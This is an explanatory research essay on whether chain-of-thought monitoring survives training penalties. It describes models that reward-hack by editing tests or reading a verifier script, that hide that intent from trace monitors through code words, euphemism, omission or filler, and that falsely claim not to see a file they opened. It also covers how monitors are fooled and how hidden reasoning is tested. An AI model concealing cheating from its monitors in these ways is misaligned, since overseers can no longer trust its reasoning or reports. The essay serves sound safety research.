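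Their own experiments show that a model can need a trace to answer correctly and still leave out of it something that influenced the answer. They gave language models difficult medical diagnosis tasks, and counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one. They then compared the model's answers with and without a given fact about the patient. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% of the correct answers. In one task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required a trace, but the traces almost never mentioned this. The result counts against the assumption that a model will write down everything important to its answer just because the task is hard, though being influenced by a detail is quite different from planning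 to cheat.

A simple hack had the advantage that Baker and colleagues could count it reliably. With a complicated hack, it would have been harder to tell whether the agent had stopped cheating or had only stopped getting caught. But because the hack was simple, the experiment provides little evidence about hacks that need a long written plan. To learn whether a penalty can make a model hide that kind of planning, we have to look at experiments such as the coin-flip task, where the model needed its trace but had no opportunity to cheat.

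Another objection is that the monitor saw only the trace, not the agent's actions. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could hack as it did only for this reason. A monitor that saw the agent delete a line from a test file would have flagged nearly every case, and in real training a developer would normally let it see everything, as OpenAI did when it monitored its frontier model. The researchers withheld the actions to study pressure on the trace alone. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it means that the honeypot results do not show how often hidden cheating would occur in ordinary training.

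Showing the monitor the actions would help less with hacks that are hard to recognize from the actions. OpenAI's example is a bug that an agent has planted in 10,000 lines of new code. *A False Average* describes traces rewritten to remove only the intent while keeping every statement about the actions true, and concludes that the usual accuracy figures overstate safety in the cases where a monitor depends on the reasoning. If a penalty made the traces of OpenAI's frontier model equally uninformative, a monitor with access to everything would have to rely on the actions, which gave a recall of 60% on the two widespread hacks. Hiding intent in the trace would therefore still make the monitor miss more hacks, though fewer than in the honeypot, where recall fell nearly to zero.

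Some conditions in real training could make concealment less likely than it was in the honeypot. An agent that rarely encounters a hack may learn to avoid it before ever trying it with an innocent-looking trace, much as many of the coin-flip runs never found a code. An agent that finds the intended task easy may never start hacking. Neither condition held in the honeypot, where the hack was always available and many of the tasks were presumably hard for the agent. Other groups have found similar concealment on other tasks, but Baker and colleagues' result doesn't establish how often it happens in a company's training runs.

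### Why a developer can't easily stop in time

If a penalty on the trace is a strict improvement early in training, a developer might apply it for a while and stop before the agent learns to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues could see when that happened because they had an independent count of cheating. A developer who has only the monitor sees the number of flagged attempts, which depends on two unknown quantities:

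share of attempts flagged = share that are cheats × the monitor's recall

Suppose the monitor flags 20% of attempts at the start of training and 1% later, with no false alarms. The agent may now be cheating about 1% of the time, with a monitor that catches nearly every case. Or it may be cheating 50% of the time, with a monitor that catches one case in fifty. The developer sees the same hoped-for drop in both situations. Test scores don't distinguish them either, because successful cheating also raises the scores.

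Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found this ambiguity in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on short Python problems. The model could see one test per problem, and the researchers hid others. The main way to cheat was to write code that just returned the answer to the visible test, so the researchers counted code as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

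One of their monitors, called Cut, kept the first quarter of the model's reasoning, had the model answer from that point several times, and measured how often those answers matched its final one. A high score meant the model had settled on its answer early, as someone copying a known result typically does. None of the monitors judged the wording of the trace. The researchers subtracted a penalty for high scores from the reward and ran the training three times, changing only the random seed.

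In all three runs, the monitor's median score at the end was zero, though the hack rates were 9%, 13% and 93%. The run with the most hacking also had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two, so a developer who kept the model with the lowest average would have chosen the one that hacked most. A similar monitor that cut the reasoning at five points also ended with a median of zero in every run, with hack rates of 16%, 88% and 94%.

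The models that hacked had learned to begin their traces with generic planning and filler, which pushed the hard-coded answer past the point where the monitor cut the reasoning. The answer still appeared in the final code. Three runs for each monitor are too few to tell how often this would happen. Unlike OpenAI's monitor, these monitors also did not read for meaning. Zhou and Tao tried a language model as a judge, but it did no better than chance at recognizing hacks, so they did not train against it. Still, the runs show that models trained identically except for the random seed can get the same low score while cheating by very different amounts, a difference that could be detected only with the hidden tests.

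A developer who had a reliable way to detect every kind of cheating could build it directly into the reward and would have little need to penalize the reasoning. People are tempted to grade the reasoning when they can't check the results well, but then they also can't measure when to stop. Restoring the original tests caught the cheating in the honeypot because the researchers knew in advance what form it would take. It would not have detected an agent that left the tests alone and wrote "return true".

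People could in principle find cheats by inspecting a sample of attempts by hand. If 5% of attempts are cheats, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the inspectors have to recognize the cheat without help from the reasoning trace, which may no longer mention it.

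## Is this substitution, euphemism or hidden reasoning?

A penalized word can disappear from a trace in several ways, some of which let a reader recover far more of the model's plan than others. Suppose training has penalized the word "skip", and an agent plans to skip a failing test. The invented examples below show six forms its trace might take.

| Outcome | What the trace might contain | What a reader could still detect | What test would identify it |
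|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "I'll bypass test 4." | The whole plan | Put the banned word back and check that the agent does the same thing |
| Arbitrary code | "Apply K to test 4," where K stands for skipping | That the text is odd, and perhaps the meaning of K after many examples | Change the symbol and see whether the action changes |
| Euphemism | "I'll bring test 4 into line with current behavior." | A hint, which the agent's actions make clearer | Have people predict the action from traces written with and without the penalty |
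| Omission | A discussion of the bug that never mentions test 4 | Only the action | Compare the trace with an independent record of what the agent did |
| Internal computation | Filler, while the network works out which test to skip | Only the action, and perhaps signs in the activations | Remove or replace the trace and see whether the agent does just as well |
| Steganographic reasoning | An ordinary passage on another subject, which the agent uses to keep track of its plan | Nothing suspicious in the text | Alter details of the passage and see whether the agent loses track |

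One trace can combine several of these. In the altered trace that OpenAI published, the agent wrote at length about a real bug, hinted at the cheat with the words "test adapted to behavior", and gave no reason for choosing the cheat over the fix. The hint looks like euphemism and the missing reason looks like omission. The agent may also have made the choice inside the network, without writing it out.

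### Synonyms and codes

A synonym can evade a word list but very few other checks. When the model in the multiplication experiment wrote "times" instead of an asterisk, a person could still follow every step, and a language model monitor presumably could too.

A code takes more work to read, because someone who doesn't know it can't tell what "S" means from a single trace. With many traces and a record of how the coin landed in each, they can count how often each letter appears with heads or tails. A letter that nearly always appears with heads means heads or something equivalent. This method requires some idea of what the code is about. A coin has only two states to record, but someone trying to decode an agent's plan would have to suspect the plan first.

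A code looks strange even if nobody has deciphered it, which gives readers a reason to look more closely. They can then change one symbol to see whether the model relies on it, as the coin-flip experiment did by forcing letters.

### The thin evidence for euphemism

Softened wording is hard to classify from the text alone because it may be accurate. A programmer correctly updating an outdated test might write "adjusting expectation". The phrase is a euphemism only if the model was disabling a check that should have stayed and would have used blunter words without the penalty. Reading the code can settle the first condition, but the second requires comparing the wording of many traces from models trained with and without the penalty.

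None of the studies described so far reports such a comparison. The direct evidence is a few published traces, such as OpenAI's, which the researchers chose as illustrations.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. In some runs, a larger language model judged the answers, and the researchers lowered the reward when it flagged a possible hack. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it. The share with printouts of labeled test cases, which can make a hack look like careful work, rose from 5% to 21%.

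These additions may have helped the model persuade the judge. But each of them correlated only very weakly with the judge's accuracy (about −0.03), and comments inside the code became, if anything, less common. The model also had no chain of thought, so all the changes were in its answers. And adding an explanation to a hack is different from describing the hack in milder words.

When AISI asked models about their own cheating, even those that acknowledged the action often described it as allowed, which is closer to softened wording. As far as AISI's account shows, no word penalty was involved, and the institute notes that the models may have misunderstood the rules. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies forms of deception by language models, uses the category "pragmatic distortion" for reasoning that is technically valid but plays down whatever would reveal misalignment.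 The category can help researchers decide what to count, but it isn't evidence that models reason this way.

Penalizing a trace could still plausibly produce euphemism. Mild phrases for dubious acts are common in human writing, so a model would not have to invent them, just as it did not have to invent "times". A researcher could test for this by collecting cheats that an independent check had confirmed, from models trained with and without the penalty, and showing the traces to readers who did not know which model wrote them. The traces would be euphemistic if readers could still name the cheat but rated the penalized model's wording as milder. If readers could not name the cheat at all, omission would be the better description.

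### Omission and computation inside the network

The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a plain case of omission. A model penalized for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way also left this out of its reasoning.

If a model leaves a hack out of its chain of thought, that doesn't show that it did any hidden reasoning, since a simple hack may not need any. To show that a model reasoned inside the network, an experimenter has to find that it can solve a multi-step problem without writing down the steps.

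*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a post proposing terms for the field, distinguishes two kinds of hidden reasoning. "Hidden parallelized reasoning" means important steps that a model computes in its activations without writing them in its chain of thought. "Neuralese" applies only to models whose design feeds internal results back into the network, which lets them reason to any depth without words. An ordinary transformer can do only the first, because it has a fixed number of layers.

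In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested the first kind on 13 leading models. They turned off written reasoning and inserted filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. Several other models gained less or nothing.

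In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did this for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and multiplied as accurately as before in the other cases. The text did not show whether the model had checked whether the product was odd.

The filler may have given the models room for extra computation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in one experiment with an open model, filler still helped after the researchers blocked it from drawing on the question. In another experiment, a probe decoded information about the correct answer from the activations over the filler. That is encouraging for monitors that use activations, although the model may not have been using that information.

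Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train a model to hide its reasoning. Qwen3-235B had to answer two mathematics questions in one reply, and the researchers lowered its reward if GPT-4o found material about the second question in the reasoning for the first. The model answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time and wrote empty text in the monitored part. Deleting that text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy to its earlier level. The model needed something in that position, but the content did not matter, so deleting a trace is a poor test of whether it contains useful reasoning unless one also tries replacing it. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models can hide reasoning under pressure, because the model could still work on the second question in the part reserved for it.

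### Two meanings of "steganographic"

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor fails to detect it and it is load-bearing, meaning the model uses it to reach the answer. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, add that the text must look like innocent reasoning about a different subject. They classify the earlier result as encoded reasoning, in which a model uses an odd notation without making it look innocent.

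| | Skaf and colleagues | Schulz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have to use the text to reach its answer? | Yes | Yes |
| What does the text have to get past? | A given monitor, which may be a word list | A reader who takes it for reasoning about something else |
| "S" and "D" for the sides of a coin | Steganographic | Encoded reasoning |
| "times" for a banned asterisk | Steganographic, until someone adds "times" to the list | Not steganographic |

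The broader definition is useful to a developer who relies on a particular monitor, because its two conditions address whether reasoning can get past that monitor. But it also makes the label depend on the monitor. The same line of multiplication counts as steganographic if the monitor checks only for asterisks, even though anyone who reads the line can follow it. Someone who sees only the word "steganographic" in the paper's title could easily imagine something much more alarming.

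The narrower definition is closer to traditional usage. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* distinguishes steganography from code words and encryption, whose presence can arouse suspicion. By that standard, "S" for heads is a code word. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, likewise separates covert encoding from overt encoding and describes the coin-flip result as a simple form of cryptographic reasoning.

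"Encoded reasoning" doesn't perfectly fit everything in the earlier experiments either. Schulz and colleagues define it as illegible, yet they also say that the reasoning of models trained against word lists stayed legible. That is true of "times", but less obviously true of "R" and "L" for a coin. "Substitution" describes both, whether or not the substitute is readable.

Applying either definition requires a monitor. Schulz and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how suspicious each text looked, from 1 to 10, and counted a text as covert if it scored 3 or less. A more perceptive reader might have classified some of the texts differently.

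A third definition tries to avoid judging how the text looks. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "steganographic gap", which depends on who can use the information in a text, as measured by the information's effects on their behavior. If a model could name the side of the coin from its own trace 98% of the time and a monitor reading the same trace could do so only 50% of the time, the gap would be large, however the trace looked. The gap would close if the monitor worked out what the letters meant. This definition treats hiding as a matter of degree, which seems sensible, though someone has to choose in advance what the monitor should try to predict.

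The difference matters when companies report on their models. OpenAI states that it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, giving the example of reasoning hidden in ordinary and seemingly unrelated text. This is the narrow sense, so the statement doesn't rule out substitutes, euphemisms or omissions. From here on, "steganographic reasoning" has this narrow meaning.

### How hard is steganographic reasoning to learn?

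Schulz and colleagues compared it with two simpler abilities, encoded reasoning and steganographic messaging. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information that the prompt supplies and does not have to work anything out. They turned off the chain of thought and had the models do the hidden work in their answers, so that poor control over the trace could not explain a failure. The hidden problems were simple tracking exercises, including a shell game with five cups and an exercise equivalent to the coin flips.

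The researchers first gave eight leading models instructions and examples, without training them. Several could hide supplied information accurately without looking suspicious. When the models had to compute the information as they wrote, they were either accurate or inconspicuous, but essentially never both. They typically got the first few steps right and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models computed those first steps internally and merely wrote them down.

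Reinforcement learning gave a similar picture. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, learned encoded reasoning almost immediately on a five-step problem, and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Its steganographic reasoning reached a plateau, with an encoding accuracy of 69% at the last evaluation, after 760 steps. Encoding accuracy is the share of intermediate results that someone who knows the scheme can correctly read back from the text. Guessing would give 50% here, so 69% may sound like partial success. But a model that got the first two results right and guessed the other three would score

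(2 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 70%

That is close to what happened. The trained model got the first result right and was near chance from the third onward, so there is little sign that it used the text to carry the calculation forward.

A failure under reinforcement learning may mean only that the model never happened to try the behavior, as in many of the coin-flip runs. Supervised fine-tuning removes this problem because the model trains on finished examples of the text it should produce. Every model reached 95% accuracy on encoded reasoning within 200 steps and on messaging within 300 to 2,100. Steganographic reasoning reached that accuracy in six of the eleven combinations of model and task, taking 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. In three of the other five, it had still failed after about ten times the messaging budget. The researchers stopped the remaining two at only twice the budget,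 so those runs are weaker evidence.

The knapsack problem was the one exception. A solver tries different ways of packing items of various weights and keeps the best one, and it hardly matters which packings it tries along the way. When this was the visible task, models learned steganographic reasoning under all three methods. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 solved a hidden 24-step problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning, which is no better than guessing. The other eight models tested this way failed.

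The reinforcement learning runs on this task are more worrying. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to perfect encoding in about twenty steps when the reward covered each intermediate result. Real training more often rewards only the final answer, and with that reward the same model learned nothing in the same time. But Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is more than ten times the size, got every final answer right by step 30 and learned to write the intermediate results without any reward for them. The researchers had supplied the encoding method, so the model did not have to invent it.

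The researchers changed one value in the hidden text to check whether successful models relied on it. After the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the rest lost track of the sequence. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence, since the change puts a model in a situation it never encountered in training.

They suspect the difficulty comes from the model having to read its last hidden result, compute the next, encode it, and continue a sensible passage about something else, all in a single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token). In the knapsack task, the model barely has to do the last of these, because any packing will do. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the places to watch are those where an agent makes many choices that seem arbitrary,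 such as variable names.

Earlier tests also found little ability of this kind. Karpov asked five models to solve mathematics problems covertly, and none produced working hidden reasoning across 83 trials. In an easier test, 28 models had to hide a counting sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right when there were four digits to encode, but only 29% when there were sixteen. Counting takes so little thought that this task is closer to hidden messaging than to hidden reasoning. Average accuracy rose with each version of Claude Opus, from 43% to 45% to 55%, so newer models may well do better.

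Another possible test is to paraphrase the trace. If hidden information depends on the exact wording, paraphrasing should destroy it and make the model's answers worse. Karpov cites an experiment in which Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and found no sign of encoding. Such a result is weak evidence against encoding, because some hidden information survives paraphrasing. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which paraphrasing did not stop models from passing hidden messages.

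A word list gives a model no incentive to learn something as difficult as disguising its reasoning as text on another topic. Once the model writes "S" for heads, it avoids the whole penalty, and disguising the sentence as a remark about gardening would not increase its reward. A language model that judges the trace could in principle create such an incentive, since it may detect odd notation. In OpenAI's honeypot, the traces did come to look innocent, but leaving reasoning out was enough to achieve this.

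### When the reasoning has to be written down

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring works much better when a model needs its chain of thought. As Bürger and colleagues summarize the argument, the models in earlier experiments where monitors failed could reach their answers without a chain of thought, so the text could be a justification added after the network had already reached an answer. When a problem takes too many steps to solve without writing them down, the model has to use the text as working memory. It could then hide its intermediate results only by disguising them while still using them, which Schulz and colleagues' results show is hard. Before their own study, Bürger and colleagues knew of only two that had clearly tested monitors on chains of thought that the model needed, and both found nearly perfect monitoring.

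If the argument holds, a developer who knows that a certain attack requires long written planning, and finds none in the trace, can conclude that the model isn't carrying out that attack. Schulz and colleagues note that this inference requires ruling out steganographic reasoning, so they set out to measure how hard such reasoning is to learn.

But a model can need its trace to reach the answer without needing it for the part that a monitor wants to know about. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis. A model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then take the patient's age into account in one step at the end without needing to write about it. A monitor reading that trace would learn nothing about the influence of age.

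They tested whether this explained why the model didn't mention patients' sex in their own experiment. They took traces the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and supplied it only at the point where the answer had settled. This changed the answer only about 7% as much as supplying it from the start. So most of the influence came through the written reasoning, even though the model almost never mentioned the patient's sex there. Apparently, a fact can bias many small steps of reasoning without any of those steps being about it.

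This is why Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only when a model has to devote many consecutive steps mainly to the matter in question. They have not tested this prediction. They make exceptions for direct pressure on the trace, for models that can control their traces well, and for illegible reasoning. A penalty on words can also produce illegible reasoning. The coin-flip letters are an example, because the model needed to write something down but not in a form that people could read.

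How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down also varies between models. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests without written reasoning or filler, GPT-5.2 solved 23.2% of the multi-step arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures because they could not control how each company ran its model, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A monitor therefore can't rely on GPT-5.5 to write out its steps on such problems, even if it could with GPT-5.2.

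OpenAI infers from the lack of steganographic reasoning in GPT-6 Astra that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous tasks fall into that group. According to Forkast, Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model pass its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. Such a model can do more steps in a row without writing them down, so more tasks may fall into that group than with earlier models.

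## Does the habit spread to words, tasks and text that were never penalized?

A developer who penalizes alarming language could leave some of it unpenalized as a check. The penalty might cover "hack" and "cheat" but not "bypass", coding tasks but not medical questions, or the final answer but not the chain of thought. The developer would hope that a model still planning to cheat would reveal it where no penalty applies. The check fails if the model also changes its writing there. Small experiments have found such changes spreading to new words, to new tasks, and from the final answer to the chain of thought.

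### From some names to others

Skaf and colleagues used the multiplication and coin-flip experiments to study how a model replaced strings they had penalized. They designed a third experiment to test whether a model would also replace strings they had not penalized. They gave a model with about 7 billion parameters short stories that tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, so it had to keep track of the characters. They penalized a small set of characters' names in its reasoning, then tested it on stories whose characters had names that never appeared in training. They ran the training with ten different seeds.

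The model also avoided many of the new names. The researchers sorted its outputs by hand according to what replaced the name, with categories that included initials, nicknames, lower-case spellings and filler words. For a character called Katherine (an invented example), the trace might have "K", "Kat", "katherine" or a neutral word that could refer to anyone.

This is less surprising than it may sound, because the test names never appeared in training and the model had no chance to learn that it could use them. A model that learns "avoid characters' names" earns the same reward during training as one that learns "avoid these particular names", and the broader rule may well be easier to learn. A fairer test would include some unpenalized names in the training stories and check whether the model kept using them.

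This spread still matters for anyone who leaves some words on a list unpenalized as a check. Words for cheating form a category, much as names do. If penalizing "hack" and "cheat" also made "bypass" rarer, a developer might mistake the disappearance of "bypass" for independent evidence that the cheating had stopped. The experiment used names, so it's a guess whether the same would happen with words for cheating.

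Skaf and colleagues go further and conclude that the model learned a general encoding scheme. Initials fit that description, since the model can apply them to any name, at least until two characters share a first letter. The other categories are harder to interpret. Skaf and colleagues traced lower-casing in some early runs to the wording of their prompt, so a lower-case name alone doesn't show that the model learned to evade the penalty. Several of the sample outputs are also garbled. A garbled trace will often lack a character's name because training damaged the model's writing, and counting it as a substitute would overstate how much the model learned.

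Checking whether the model uses the substitutes would settle this. The researchers did not repeat the forced-letter test from the coin-flip task on the stories, where it could have been even more informative. If someone swapped the initials of two characters halfway through a trace, a model that relied on the initials should answer as though the characters had changed places, while one that was guessing or reasoning silently should not. Someone who had worked on the names experiment wrote, in a comment on another group's post, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, that the team had since confirmed that the filler names "can be load bearing". The comment gives no figures. For now, the evidence that the model also avoids new names is fairly good, but the evidence that it uses the substitutes for them as a working code is weak.

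### From some tasks to others

Names are easy to recognize as a class, but cheating looks different from task to task, so a model might learn to conceal one kind and still write openly about another. A later study tested this on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, using multiple-choice questions with leaked information. The model was instructed to ignore the leak but rewarded for choosing the answer the leak pointed to.

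| Task | What the model was shown | Answer that earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing score | Grader's scores for each option, which were wrong | The option with the high score |
| Factual sycophancy | What the user believes | The one that agrees with the user |
| Code selection | A few narrow tests | A faulty function that passes them |
| World-affecting reward | A benefit to the user | The morally corrupt option |
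| Medical sycophancy (test only) | A user's false and dangerous medical belief | None, since the researchers never trained on it |

The researchers took the first four tasks from earlier work, which had found that reward hacking can spread from one task to another. They trained each model on three of the four, together with 800 ordinary exam questions meant to keep its general behavior stable, and tested it on the fourth task and the medical one. They repeated this with each of the four left out in turn, using four seeds. During training, a language model read either the chain of thought or a user-facing summary, depending on the run, and reduced the reward if the text revealed the hack.

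When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models hacked nearly every time on the training tasks and the monitor flagged almost nothing, much as in OpenAI's honeypot. On tasks they had not trained on, including the medical questions, the models still chose the answer that the leak favored, and the monitor still flagged almost none of their traces.

The published graphs of this result show the clearest examples out of four runs, so they establish that the spread can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Each run also had a penalty in one place or the other, so there was no comparison model trained without one. This matters because Yan and Hewitt's models produced uninformative traces even without a penalty.

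The models may also have learned a much narrower rule than concealment, such as "use what is between the tags and don't discuss it." That rule would have been enough in training, where the leak always appeared between the same pair of tags. The researchers checked this by rewriting the test questions to mix the leak into ordinary prose. For Qwen3-8B, the concealment still carried over when the task left out of training was code selection or revealing score, but not when it was factual sycophancy. The fourth case did not follow the pattern either. The tags therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

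Finally, none of these hacks requires written reasoning. A model can pick the option with the highest leaked score just by reading the scores, so the study, like OpenAI's honeypot, can't show whether a model would also hide a hack that it had to plan in writing.

The researchers describe three patterns in the traces. In some, the model seemed to misunderstand the question and ended with what looked like a random guess. In others, it wrote sentences with little bearing on the question, such as remarks on the grammar of the prompt. The rest looked like normal work but still arrived at the favored answer. The researchers call the first pattern feigned uncertainty, which suggests a strategy, but a model could write like this without one if training reinforced such traces. In most of these tasks the rewarded answer is wrong, so a trace that leads to it without giving the real reason has to contain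 an error, a gap or something irrelevant.

Which explanation is right makes little difference for monitoring. A developer who reserved one task as a check and saw clean traces on it would learn very little about whether the model was still cheating.

### From the answer back to the reasoning

thezvi's rule against training on the trace assumes that a penalty on the output leaves the trace alone. OpenAI had also proposed keeping traces informative by training only against monitors that can't see them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, challenges that assumption. When its researchers penalized something in the final output, it also became rarer in the chain of thought. They call this feedback spillover.

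*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025), an early version of the work, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles with a reward for the right answer and a penalty on the text that followed the reasoning. In one puzzle, the model read which objects had set off a detector, had to work out whether a new object would too, and gave its answer with a short explanation. Each use of the word "detector" in that explanation reduced its reward, up to a fixed maximum. The word also became less common in the reasoning, and it disappeared completely in one run that the researchers picked as an illustration.

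That task involved no cheating, so the researchers built another that required it. The model saw a grid of zeros and ones and had to find the size of the largest connected group of ones. It submitted its answer by running a script called verifier.py, which compared the answer with a value stored under the name GROUND_TRUTH. They had added a random number to the stored value, so the correct answer would always fail. To pass, the model had to open the script and read the stored value, or change the script to accept any answer.

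They first penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, and the model passed as often as before. The model now typically called the stored value "the answer", and one trace contained the words "the verifier is expecting the answer" 22. The spillover had replaced the phrase with a synonym, as the ban on the asterisk did in the multiplication experiment, and a reader can still tell what the model has done.

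Penalizing meaning instead of words had a different effect. The researchers replaced the word count with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the model's explanations and lowered the reward if they showed that it was reading the script. Early in training, the model openly mentioned in its traces that the stored value was 7. In later traces, it only worked through the grid again and never mentioned the script. In its output, it often claimed that it couldn't see the script's code, even in the same turn in which it opened the file. The judge's instructions may have encouraged this, because they reserved the bad grade for cases where the model was undoubtedly reading the code and doing no legitimate reasoning. A paragraph of plausible work on the grid could therefore be enough to avoid the penalty.

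### Rohin Shah's doubts about the early results

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the post with several caveats. The hack was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. There was only one task of this kind, so the model could learn tricks specific to it. The researchers had sabotaged the task so that only cheating could earn the reward. And the penalty was about as close to grading the reasoning as it could be without the judge seeing that reasoning, because the judge saw the model's explanation of each command but not the command itself.

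The result is limited by the fact that the judge could not see the command. If it could, it would have seen the model open the script, and the penalty would have discouraged the cheating as well as the talk about it. The experiment is therefore a fair model of a developer who grades how a response reads, but not of one who grades everything the agent does.

Shah also doubted that the results were very worrying. With the penalty, the judge's measure of how much the trace discussed reading the script fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, but the pass rate also fell, from 93.8% to 82.6%. Since passing required cheating, one could say that the penalty succeeded in reducing the bad behavior. However, passes fell by only about 12% in relative terms, while discussion of the script, which was the evidence of cheating in the trace, fell by about 60%. lukemarks added that a run of 40,000 episodes instead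 of 10,000 ended with a measure of 0.05 and a pass rate of 87%. If that single run is typical, more training makes the trace less informative while the cheating partly recovers.

Shah also asked how many attempts the effect had taken, because an effect that appeared only after a long search would be good news for monitoring. "Detector" and "ground truth" were the first words the researchers tried. They did try several judge prompts, but only to find one that made the output penalty work sensibly, and they report the first that did. So the effect was easy to produce, at least in a setting designed for it.

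Tomek Korbak, first author of the position paper on monitorability, objected that a model can stop writing a single word by lowering that word's score at the last stage of the network, where it chooses the next token. This would remove the word everywhere, in the trace as well as the output, without changing the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this was a good reason to distrust the word penalties on their own, and said it was why they had tried the judge.

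### How the penalty gets into the trace

The researchers propose two mechanisms. The first, which they call parametric spillover, is possible because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. Training it to produce harmless-looking answers changes weights it also uses for reasoning, so its reasoning may come to look harmless too. Korbak's example is an extreme case of this.

The other depends on the order in which the model writes. Each token depends on those before it, so what the trace contains affects what the answer is likely to contain. Suppose that every answer is correct and earns 1, and that mentioning the script in the answer costs 0.5. If the trace mentions the script, the answer does so 60% of the time; if the trace doesn't, the answer does so 20% of the time. The average rewards are then

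trace mentions the script: 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

trace does not mention it: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Although nobody graded the traces, those that leave out the script still receive more reward, so training makes them more common. The researchers call this conditional spillover.

The arithmetic of training shows where it comes in. In the simple method that the early experiments used, each update changes the model in proportion to

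$$(r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}}) \times (g_{\text{CoT}} + g_{\text{out}})$$

where the first bracket adds the reward for the task and the (negative) penalty. In the second, the two terms are the changes to the weights that would make this chain of thought and this output more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, one of which is the penalty times the change for the chain of thought. That product discourages the trace because of something in the answer.

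Each mechanism suggests its own remedy. Against conditional spillover, a developer can delete the offending product, which leaves

$$r_{\text{task}} \times g_{\text{CoT}} + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}}) \times g_{\text{out}}$$

Reward targeting gives the trace credit only for the task and applies the penalty only to the text it was about. In the example above, both kinds of trace would count as earning 1. This doesn't solve the problem of shared weights, because training on the output still changes the network that writes the trace.

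A developer can counter parametric spillover by using two models, one that writes the reasoning and one that reads it and writes the answer. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed this arrangement as "Shoggoth + Face", and the researchers renamed it "Mind & Face". If only the Face learns to sound harmless, the Mind can't pick up the habit through shared weights, because the two models have none. But the Mind can still get a higher reward for reasoning that makes the Face's answers look harmless, so conditional spillover remains.

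The early results are consistent with this. When "ground truth" was penalized, only 5 of 10 runs with Mind & Face alone had the phrase more often in the trace than the ordinary penalty runs did. Mind & Face did not completely prevent spillover, which the researchers took as some evidence that the order of writing matters as well as the weights.

### Testing the two remedies

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, then tested both remedies, separately and together, on three tasks and averaged the results over ten runs. On each task they also trained one set of models with no penalty and another with a penalty but no remedy.

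| Task and model | What the output penalty targeted | Effect on the trace | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an answer through a script that contains it (Qwen3-8B) | The word "verifier" or, in other runs, talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the script, though nearly every answer was still right | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative vanished | Most of it came back, with the same reward |
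| Answering a question with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still took its answer from the hint | About as many mentions as without a penalty, but a reward close to zero |

The best evidence comes from the script task, a revised version of the earlier task with a larger model. The answer was random, so a model could reliably find it only by reading the script. When a model submitted the right answer and its trace didn't mention the script, we know the model had read the script and the trace left that out. This was true whether the penalty used a word match or a judge.

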